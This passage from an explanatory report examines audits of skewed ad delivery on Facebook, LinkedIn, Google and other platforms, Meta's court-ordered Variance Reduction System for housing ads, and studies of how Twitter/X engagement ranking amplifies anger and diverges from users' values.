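| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewelry stores) |

Both ads in a pair ran at the same time, targeted the same audience, and had a budget of $50 each. Any change in who was online or what other advertisers bid would therefore affect both equally. If the platform showed the Instacart ad to a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, qualifications could not explain the gap.

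Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of women among the views of the two ads, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of views, and s the share of women in all those views combined. The test statistic is

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant. In one LinkedIn run, women accounted for 232 of the Instacart ad's 426 identifiable views (54.5%) and 233 of the Domino's ad's 474 (49.2%). Z is about 1.6, so this gap does not count as skew.

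On Facebook, all nine comparisons (three pairs, each with three audiences) showed significant skew in the direction of the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine showed significant skew, a sales comparison with a Z of 2.15, and Imana and colleagues give contradictory accounts of its direction. Z was 11 or more in the Facebook sales comparisons, so the platforms clearly differed.

LinkedIn's result is still less certain than it looks. The same gap between the Domino's and Instacart ads would have been statistically significant with about 50% more views. LinkedIn also hides viewers' locations in counties where only one or two people saw an ad, so the researchers could not infer the viewer's sex for 31% to 44% of views in the runs they list.

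These ads used an objective that favors people likely to respond. Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook test with the *reach* objective, under which the platform tries to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gap narrowed for all three pairs, but seven of the nine comparisons remained significant. An employer that chooses reach therefore only partly corrects the skew, and gives up the search for likely applicants. The remaining skew is also harder to blame on the advertiser, who never asked for clicks.

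### A careers ad that reached fewer women

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an ad that women saw less often than men, even though women were more responsive to it. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). The ad said only "Information about STEM careers", with a picture representing those fields. It ran on Facebook in 191 countries, and all adults were eligible to see it.

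Men viewed the ads about 2.53 million times, 28% more than women, who viewed them 1.98 million times. Among people aged 35 to 44, men had 45% more views than women. Yet women clicked at a higher average rate, 0.167% compared with 0.131% for men.

Lambrecht and Tucker considered several explanations. Women had plenty of opportunities to see the ad, since they used Facebook more actively than men did. Local attitudes did not seem to be the reason, because the gap in the number of people reached was no smaller in countries where women had more schooling, more paid work or stronger legal equality.

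The remaining explanation was price. Facebook's suggested bids averaged about five cents more per click for women than for men, with the largest differences at ages 25 to 44. The website had set the same maximum bid for both sexes, 20 cents in most countries, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women. It paid an average of about 12 cents per click for both, so an advertiser that looked only at its bills would not have noticed the problem.

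Women who clicked on one online retailer's ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, which may explain why other advertisers pay more to reach women. A shop selling picture frames can therefore reduce the number of women who see a careers ad, even if neither advertiser nor the platform intends it.

This explanation is plausible but not proven, as Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge. The high click rate among women does not fully rule out a biased prediction, because if the algorithm picked only the women it predicted were most likely to click, they would click more often than women in general. Facebook may also have classified the picture as more interesting to men, as it apparently did with the transparent images. The budget test by Ali and colleagues supports the price explanation, but their other tests show that prediction matters too.

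Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads on three other services in the United States, but moving the ad did not help. The table leaves out users whose sex was unknown to the platform.

| Platform | Views by women | Views by men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,983,915 | 2,531,798 | 44% |
| Google Display Network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 41% |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | 44% |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 14% |

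On Instagram, women clicked less often than men and their clicks cost almost twice as much, which may explain why the gap there was so large. If the cause is competition for women's attention across the whole advertising market, advertisers can do little to avoid the gap by switching platforms.

### The correction that Facebook refused

In the auction example, a higher bid for women removed the skew. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with separate campaigns for women and men, each with its own budget. Facebook automatically rejected the ad because it did not let advertisers exclude either sex from an employment-related ad.

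Facebook's own policy stopped them, and the company justified that policy by the need to comply with federal employment discrimination law. Lambrecht and Tucker write that it was unclear how the law applied to targeted advertising, or whether it would forbid a company from using targeting to make sure that more women saw a job opportunity.

Facebook's 2019 legal settlement then removed the option to target US housing, employment and credit ads by gender. This prevented one direct form of discrimination, but it also stopped advertisers from paying the extra cost to reach women, and it left in place the skew that arises after targeting.

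Advertisers might be able to get around the ban by uploading contact lists. The auditors used such lists to build audiences with a known mix of sexes or races, and other researchers have shown that advertisers can use them to discriminate. But an employer would need the data to build a list of mostly women, and uploading it would risk breaking the policy against excluding a sex.

Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could instead offer to distribute an ad equally across demographic groups. This would let an employer request balanced delivery but not exclude a group. It would also leave the correction to the platform, which knows the prices and predictions for each user. Meta later built its own automatic correction, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), for housing, employment and credit ads.

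### What the correction costs where targeting remains

Political advertisers on Facebook could still target liberal or conservative audiences in 2019, so their ads show how much it costs to overcome the skew in the platform's ad delivery. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent over $13,000 on ads for Bernie Sanders, ads for Donald Trump and neutral ads encouraging people to vote. They first targeted all three at the same audiences of registered Democrats and Republicans. Democrats made up 47% of the people who saw the neutral ad, almost 70% of those who saw the Sanders ad and less than 40% of those who saw the Trump ad.

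The researchers then gave each ad separate budgets for liberals and conservatives and ran it for a week. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 conservatives and the Trump ad reached 7,588. Facebook charged them $15.39 per thousand views for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad. By the end of the week, the Sanders ad had reached 17,964 conservatives and the Trump ad 21,792, so a campaign could reach most of the people it wanted if it kept paying.

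The price rose steeply as the ad ran out of people who were easy to reach. Showing the Sanders ad to the first thousand liberals cost about $5, and to the first thousand conservatives about $10. After the ad had reached 10,000 people in each group, the next thousand cost about $15 for liberals and $37 for conservatives. A small campaign would probably stop long before reaching that many people.

In another test, the researchers made ads that looked the same to every user and led to the same voter registration page. But when Facebook's software checked the link, the researchers' server sent it a copy of the Trump or Sanders campaign site. Delivery was still skewed, and reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the supposed Sanders ad as with the supposed Trump ad. Users' reactions can't account for this, since they saw identical ads.

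However, when the audience consisted of people who had donated to the campaigns, the three ads reached similar proportions of each side's donors. Ali and colleagues speculate that Facebook knew too little about these people to predict their interests. If so, the skew results partly from the platform's information about users, which a campaign can't remove.

A campaign might not notice the problem, because Facebook did not break down its reports by political leaning. Restricting political targeting, as Google announced it would do in late 2019, would not necessarily lead to more mixed audiences, because a broader target audience gives the platform more people to choose from. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, a poster summarizing this research, Korolova and Mislove (2022) accept that banning narrow targeting might limit some harms but expect it to give platforms even more power.

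Even a permitted correction needs regular adjustment. Men received 48.6% of the views in the state agency's conversions campaign on Google Search. When Corpus and Koenecke split the money equally between women and men, the male share rose to 52.6%, which skewed an almost balanced campaign. In the clicks campaign, spending about 52% of the money on women instead of half would have evened out the views, if prices had stayed the same.

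### College ads and race

Racial skew in ad delivery is harder for advertisers to correct than skew by sex because Meta neither lets them target by race nor reports delivery by race. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the paired method to college ads. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have faced accusations of targeting racial minorities, and research has linked them to more loan defaults and lower earnings.

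The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. The ads in each pair used similar text and a picture of a campus or logo, and ran for 24 hours, targeting an audience with equal numbers of Black and white people. The researchers tested each pair twice, swapping the regions they drew the two groups from.

The for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The researchers then switched to pictures from the colleges' real advertising, in which the for-profit colleges more often showed Black faces and the public ones more often showed white faces. The skew grew and became significant for all three pairs. Between Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example, the gap rose from 7 to 11 percentage points.

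They also advertised three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Black users made up 52% of those who saw the ad for DeVry University and 44% of those who saw the Colorado State ad running alongside it. A university that had changed its recruitment practices and chosen a balanced audience could therefore still reach Black users disproportionately. A more neutral picture would reduce the skew but probably not remove it, and the university would have no breakdown by race to check the result.

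The evidence of discrimination is somewhat less direct here than in the job study, because the colleges differ in reputation and people may respond to a name they recognize. Imana and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing colleges that were not elite and showing the ads far from their campuses. They also rely on *disparate impact*, a legal doctrine under which the platform must justify unequal outcomes, whatever their cause. The VRS did not cover education ads when they ran these tests in 2023 and 2024.

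### The platform's defense

When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over housing ads in 2019, Facebook said the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system created discrimination. After Ali and colleagues published their results, Facebook told The Intercept that it had changed its targeting tools and was examining delivery. By 2021 it was arguing mainly about how relevant ads were to users.

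Relevance is a reasonable aim for many products. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop, with little apparent harm to anyone. Corpus and Koenecke also point out that if one group clicks more often than another, equal delivery will produce fewer clicks even when every prediction is perfect.

The defense is weaker for jobs. A prediction based on past behavior can be accurate and still reproduce an old imbalance, because people can't respond to openings they never see. Korolova told The Intercept that earlier clicks might explain the skew, but did not accept this as a justification when the advertiser had clearly asked for a broad audience. The reach results support that objection, because an employer that chooses reach has already shown it is willing to give up some clicks.

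### What an outside audit cannot see

Auditors see who received their ads, but not the estimated action rates, quality scores or competing bids. So they can show that a platform treats two ads differently, but not which part of the system is responsible. They also cannot tell how many other ads have the same problem, because they measure only the ones they bought.

The paired method also misses any skew that two ads share, because it only compares them with each other. If both reach an audience that is 70% male, the test shows no skew. Anything that affects every ad equally, such as the higher price of reaching women, cancels out, so Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM ad could have passed a paired test. This cancellation makes the method good evidence about the platform's algorithm, but LinkedIn's good result does not assure an employer that women and men will see its ads equally often.

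Publishing the algorithm might not reveal the problem either. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that inspectors of Facebook's code would probably have found a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down, which looks harmless unless one knows that showing ads to women costs more. Inspectors would also need the prices and delivery records.

Audits are also too expensive for most advertisers to run themselves. The 2021 job study cost close to $5,000 in ads and took several months to prepare. Imana and colleagues considered discounts for auditors, but feared that ordinary advertisers would pose as auditors to get them.

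Newer research also covers TikTok, often by studying what users see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) examines advertising to minors there and describes a method in which researchers imitate users' behavior and record what the platform recommends. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) studies how the type of interaction and the price of the device affect TikTok ads. Such studies can show that different users receive different ads. To find out whether an advertiser could correct the difference, researchers would have to buy ads and change the budget, objective and audience, as Corpus and Koenecke did on Google.

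## The Meta settlement and its legally required change to ad delivery

In a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to change its ad delivery in a way that no advertiser could. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts the bids of housing ads to bring the audience that sees an ad closer, by sex and estimated race, to the audience that was eligible to see it. Meta and outside researchers have both measured the system's benefits and drawbacks by comparing delivery with and without it.

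### How the agreement came about

In August 2018 an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The department investigated and formally charged the company in March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case, and the two sides extended the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated. The Justice Department sued and filed a settlement on June 21, 2022, and the court approved the settlement six days later.

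In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denies any wrongdoing but agrees to build the VRS, keep its existing ban on targeting options related to protected traits, and stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The civil penalty was $115,054, the most the law then allowed. That is trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the government's bargaining power probably came from the prospect of a trial.

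The agreement left open how much the VRS had to achieve. If the two sides had not agreed on targets by the end of 2022, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its case. Meta described its tests to the Justice Department every month while preparing to propose targets. The government could not run the algorithm itself, so it had to negotiate the targets largely from Meta's own results. The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, which extended the agreement to four years.

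### How the agreement measures skew

The agreement compares two figures for each demographic group. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the views of the ad in question. *Variance* is then

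variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum runs over two sexes or four categories of race and ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic and other).

Suppose an ad's eligible audience contains 1,000 women who each saw 300 ads last month and 1,000 men who each saw 200. Women saw 300,000 of the 500,000 ads, so their eligible ratio is 0.60. If women receive 450 of the new ad's 1,000 views, their delivery ratio is 0.45, and

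variance = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15

or 15%. To bring it to zero, 150 of the views would have to go to women instead of men. Women would then have 60% of the views, although they are only half of the eligible people.

The agreement sets targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a given threshold (10% or 5%) over a four-month period. It does not limit the variance of any single ad. Ads with fewer than 300 views don't count. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) is the fifth report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as the independent reviewer. The table compares the report's results with those from the first period, for ads with more than 1,000 views.

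| Limit on variance | Target, early 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and coverage rose as the targets did. The two periods are not perfectly comparable, because the 2023 figures left out ads that started running before the period began. Even in 2024, about one in seven of these ads did not meet the 10% limit by race.

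### How the VRS changes bids

Meta's engineers describe the system in a technical paper, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. It works in a loop:

1. The advertiser declares that the ad is for housing, and the ad starts to run.
2. After a batch of views, the system counts how many went to each group. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes. It then adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals' privacy.
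3. It compares the counts with the eligible ratios and notes whether each group has had too many views or too few.
4. When the ad could next appear on someone's screen, a controller looks at those notes and at a numerical summary of that person's activity. It decides whether to favor the ad.
5. The system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a *VRS multiplier* that depends on the decision, and the auction goes ahead as usual. The new views enter the next count.

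In the invented example from the previous section, a job ad won twice as many auctions for men as for women. A multiplier of 2 on the bids for women would have evened out the views.

The controller isn't given anyone's sex or race, so to adjust delivery it has to learn, in effect, to guess a user's group from other data. It learns which patterns of activity go with which group through reinforcement learning, in a simulation built from records of past auctions. Suppose women have had too few views and the next batch of ten goes to seven women and three men. Leaving out the noise, the reward for that batch is 7 − 3 = 4. The controller isn't told which of the ten were women, but over many batches it can learn which kinds of user tend to raise the reward.

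The system can detect the direction of a gap but not its size, and it uses one fixed multiplier to raise bids and another to lower them. Timmaraju and colleagues set the first so that it would lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. The second would push the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time, so the downward adjustment is more reliable.

The system uses separate controllers for sex and race, and it raises a bid only if both signal an increase. In the version that can also lower bids, it lowers the bid otherwise. As described, that version would respond to an ad that has reached too few women and too few Black users by raising the bid only for people it classifies as Black women and lowering it for everyone else.

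### What Meta's own tests found

Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions, first in simulation and then for two weeks on Meta's live platforms. The table gives the reduction in the share of housing ads that exceeded the 10% limit, compared with ads that ran without the VRS.

| Version | Test | By sex | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | Simulation | 84.08% | 50.79% |
| Raises and lowers bids | Simulation | 92.25% | 67.68% |
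| Raises bids only | Live | 53.77% | 30.45% |
| Raises and lowers bids | Live | 76.36% | 53.95% |

These are relative reductions, so if 40 in every 100 ads had exceeded the limit by race, the better version would have left about 18 above it. The live results are well below the simulated ones, which Timmaraju and colleagues attribute to the overhead of running the system for real users and to differences between the simulated auctions and real ones. The simulations of trading agents may also differ from real use, and none of them had a live test to compare with.

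Being able to lower bids made a large difference in both settings. But an ad can also meet the limit by losing auctions for the group it had reached too often, even if it doesn't win more auctions for anyone else.

### An independent test with paired ads

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a way to switch the VRS on and off from outside Meta. Meta applies the VRS to any ad the advertiser labels as a housing ad. Real housing ads must carry that label, so the researchers used non-housing ads and ran each one twice, once with the label and once without.

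They chose six ads that they expected to be delivered unevenly or that covered areas with a risk of discrimination: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each ad had three audiences and separate tests for race and sex, which made 36 pairs in total.

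In all 18 tests by race, variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the VRS, so there was less to correct.

The researchers did not know the eligible ratios that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery of all the ads that had the VRS switched on. This is circular, because it assumes that the VRS was set to the correct ratios and met them on average. However, Meta's own estimates of audience size provided a good cross-check. Meta could not match every name on the uploaded lists to an account, but its estimates implied that about 43% of the people it did match were Black and 45% were men. Average delivery was 42% to Black people and 45% to men.

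The ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, since reaching fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person.

The two ads in each pair ran on different audiences so that they would not compete with each other, and other advertisers' bids may have differed between those audiences. Any other change that Meta makes to ads labelled as housing would also count as an effect of the VRS here. Both problems make the exact cost less certain, but neither casts much doubt on the results by race, which were the same in every pair.

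The researchers expected the hair product ad to skew towards Black women. In four of six tests, it reached fewer people in both of the groups compared, an outcome known as *levelling down*. In a fifth, it reached far fewer people in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. The strong downward multiplier may partly explain this, though Meta could have changed its settings since 2023.

This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives. The VRS is an optimizer whose objective includes the balance of views but not the number of people reached or the advertiser's costs. The number of people reached fell and costs rose, but these losses were modest compared with the collapse in the theorem, presumably because the ordinary auction still favored showing the ad.

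### Weaker effects where the law did not require them

The settlement covers only housing. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced that the company had extended the VRS to employment and credit ads in the United States and would extend it to housing and employment ads in Canada.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under the US labels too, with three audiences for each:

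| Label on the ad | Share of views that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance stayed above the 10% limit for the employment and credit labels. The test used a single ad, so the effect may be larger for others. But Meta had the same system available for housing, employment and credit ads, and the large effect appeared only for housing, where a court could enforce a target. Meta has published no targets for the other two. An employer who relied on Meta's announcement would probably expect more balanced delivery than it got.

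### What the targets leave out

The agreement counts views instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that if the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. They propose measuring *reach*, the number of different people who see the ad.

Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. Meta must bring 81% of the larger ads within 10% by race, and it may choose which 19% to leave out. To see how much this could matter, the researchers examined 32,867 US political ads from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion views. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of the views. At the 5% limit, Meta may leave out 39% of ads, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of the views.

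That calculation shows what the terms permit but is not evidence that Meta did it. The reviewer's figures are slight evidence against it. In mid-2024, coverage by race was 85.5% among ads with more than 1,000 views but 83.8% when smaller ads were included, so the smallest ads complied less often. But the upper category has no ceiling, so a few enormous campaigns could miss the limit without noticeably changing its coverage rate. Separate targets for different sizes of campaign, as Imana and colleagues recommend, would remove this uncertainty.

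The targets also allow levelling down, because they don't prevent the total number of views from falling. The researchers suggest requiring that an ad get at least as many views as it would without the VRS, or changing how Meta sets prices so that the platform bears part of the cost.

A limit in percentage points can also fail to protect small groups. If Hispanic users make up 8% of an ad's eligible audience and none of them see it, the variance is only 8% as long as no other group gets less than its share of views, so the ad passes.

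*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the same evaluation, adds that the VRS does not account for traits such as disability and national origin, which the Fair Housing Act also protects. The VRS also does not account for combinations of traits. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and Black women and white men each get half the views. Variance is then zero for both sex and race, because half the views go to women and half to Black users, but Black men and white women never see the ad.

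Ebadolahi also wants the goal to be independent of earlier ad delivery. The eligible ratio depends on earlier delivery because it gives more weight to people Meta has already shown more ads to. The ratio also takes the advertiser's targeting as given. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white area, the VRS's goal will be a mostly white audience.

### What the independent reviewer could check

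Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. The agreement excluded any firm that had already worked for either side in the case.

For each housing ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of views by group, the corresponding numbers for the eligible audience, and its own calculation of variance. Guidehouse repeated the calculation and got the same coverage to the first decimal place. Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse checked Meta's arithmetic but not the counts behind it. Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no cost data, so it couldn't have discovered that reach had fallen.

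Besides rechecking Meta's calculations, Guidehouse simulated 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, ran them through its own version of the method, and compared the results with Meta's. This confirmed that Meta's sampling of eligible users was consistent with random selection and showed that coverage depends on the confidence threshold for assigning a race to a user. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because it is common practice.

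The firm also tested how much the flaws it found in the real data could affect the results. It treated every ad with an unusually small sample or inconsistent counts as a failure. For ads with at least 300 views, this lowered coverage by race from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. These checks give good reason to trust the calculation, but none of them would have caught a false count at the source.

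The paired ads fill part of that gap because they measured delivery without relying on the figures Meta gave the reviewer. Imana and colleagues recommend that official reviewers run such ads themselves. The agreement let Guidehouse request any information it needed to verify the targets, but the targets did not cover costs or reach.

Enforcement would have been slow in any case. The reviewer's findings could trigger the agreement's dispute procedure only after Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods. The government then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court.

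### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler correction. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that targeted everyone and had the VRS switched on. As before, they made 36 comparisons, covering six ads and three audiences with separate tests for race and sex.

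In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men than the VRS did for the same money. The researchers plot these results but give no average, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

The likely explanation is that a separate budget for each group guarantees spending on that group and lets the platform find the cheapest views within it, while the VRS applies a fixed multiplier that may be larger than a given auction requires. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that some of the VRS's extra cost isn't needed to achieve balance. It doesn't show that balance adds no cost, because the comparison was with the VRS and not with an uncorrected ad.

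Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal views, as the state agency found on Google Search. Imana and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the method as an example of what is possible rather than a finished solution.

An ordinary advertiser could rarely use this method for the ads that matter most, because it requires targeting by sex and race, which Meta doesn't offer for them. The researchers got around this by using voter records that list both, but few landlords could or should do the same when the law forbids them to discriminate. The number of campaigns also grows quickly. Two sexes and the agreement's four racial categories already require eight campaigns, so a $20 budget leaves $2.50 for each.

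Meta could do the splitting itself. It already estimates race for the VRS and offers tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically. Advertisers would then see a plain rule, such as equal spending per group, instead of a multiplier that Meta does not disclose.

The experiment suggests that a college that wants a racially balanced audience could now label its ad as housing, as the researchers did with their two university ads, and accept a higher cost per person. Meta is not known to reject such ads. But an advertiser that depends on its account might not want to base its recruitment policy on a false label.

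### Meta's position

Meta has never accepted that its delivery system broke the law. It presents the VRS as part of a longer effort on civil rights, and Austin writes that the company could not wait to act until the industry agreed on what fairness means. *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes the goal as reducing variance "no matter the cause of that variance". That means correcting the skew even when the predictions behind it are accurate, which is a significant concession from a company that had defended skewed delivery as relevance.

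The same post acknowledges that ads with few views give the system little opportunity to correct itself, that measurements arrive late, and that a system with several goals is unlikely to achieve all of them perfectly. Meta also planned to cover age discrimination, but Ebadolahi reported in June 2025 that the VRS still covered only race and gender.

### After the settlement's term

The agreement was due to end on June 27, 2026. The order requiring the VRS, the court's power to enforce that order, and the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations all lasted only for the agreement's term. From that date, unless the parties had changed the terms, Meta could switch off or weaken the VRS without breaching the settlement, though the Fair Housing Act would still apply.

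It is unclear whether the VRS is still running. The Justice Department's page about the case, which dates from January 2025, lists no reviewer's report later than the one on mid-2024. Five more reporting periods were due to end before the agreement did. Meta said in December 2023 that it would post further reports alongside Austin's announcement, but it had posted none there by July 2026.

Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for software developers updated in May 2026, still requires advertisers to label their ads and explains that a broader category for financial products replaced credit in January 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a version of Meta's help page from September 2026 that still lists employment, housing and financial products. But restrictions on these ads are older than the VRS, so the labels could easily outlast it.

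Outsiders can check without Meta's help whether the VRS is still working. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser, and repeating their 18 paired tests by race would cost $720 in ads. If labeling an ad as housing no longer changed who saw it, either the VRS has stopped working or Meta has switched it off.

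## Audits and field experiments on social media feeds

Besides showing ads, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) use a ranking algorithm to decide which ordinary posts people see and in what order. Outsiders have even less control over this algorithm than advertisers have over ad delivery. For example, users can't bid to see more of a friend's posts, and a newspaper has no way to stop the algorithm from ranking angrier posts above its own. The company that runs each platform both develops and deploys the algorithm, so the people trying to impose different values on it are mostly users and researchers.

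### How a less valued post ranks higher

*Engagement-based ranking* orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or otherwise react. The platform multiplies the chance of each reaction, p, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of reaction, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

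Suppose the algorithm can show a user either a friend's news about recovering from an operation or a politician's insult aimed at the user's party. The user would rather see the friend's news. The chances in this table are invented, likes have a weight of 1, and the example leaves out all other reactions.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if replies weigh 1 | Score if replies weigh 27 |
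|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's news | 10% | 0.2% | 0.102 | 0.154 |
| Politician's insult | 1% | 2% | 0.030 | 0.550 |

With equal weights, the friend's news comes first. The order flips at a reply weight of 5, and at a weight of 27 the insult scores more than three times as high as the news. The predictions may be perfectly accurate, since this user really is ten times as likely to reply to the insult, but the score has no term for whether the user is glad to have seen the post.

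### What Twitter's ranking amplified

To find out how often this happens, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what a *reverse-chronological* feed would have shown. Comparing the two lists separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of whom the user chose to follow. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

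The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. Researchers often call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. "Hostility" means a post's author attacks people on the other political side.

| Rating | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
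| Hostility | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and reading them made people both happier and angrier. But users liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Other audits support the findings on content, including one cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), in which the timeline favored emotionally charged and toxic posts.

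Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative feed by taking each user's 20 or so tweets and keeping the ten that the user had most clearly asked to see. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. But almost all of the political improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that follows users' stated wishes could therefore be more pleasant and also more one-sided.

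A small adjustment largely avoided this trade-off. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. A real platform would choose from far more than 20 posts, so it might find more civil posts from the other side.

The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Over time, the algorithm influences whom people follow and what kinds of posts authors think will succeed, so some of its effects appear in both feeds.

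### Why values and engagement diverge on X

Epstein and colleagues asked whether X's algorithm promotes what its users say they care about. In September and October 2024, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 715 US users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected each person's algorithmic "For You" feed and recent posts from the accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgments then labelled the values each post expressed.

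The researchers estimated how much more likely a post was to reach the For You feed if it expressed a given value. They compared the resulting ranking of values with each user's own, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, a moderate match, and −0.15 for the values the algorithm amplified. The algorithm amplified posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and concern for all people.

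| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a second study, amplification was −0.199 for Democrats but slightly positive (0.037) for Republicans. The difference between the parties is therefore better established than the claim that the algorithm works against everyone's values.

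Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but with a weight of up to 27 they could dominate the score. A Democrat who argues with a post may cause the algorithm to show them more posts like it, which leads to more arguments.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers could analyse only 961 reactions by 149 people, which suggests about 65 replies in total. The study was observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs direct testing. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because most reactions were likes and reposts, and those went to posts that matched users' values.

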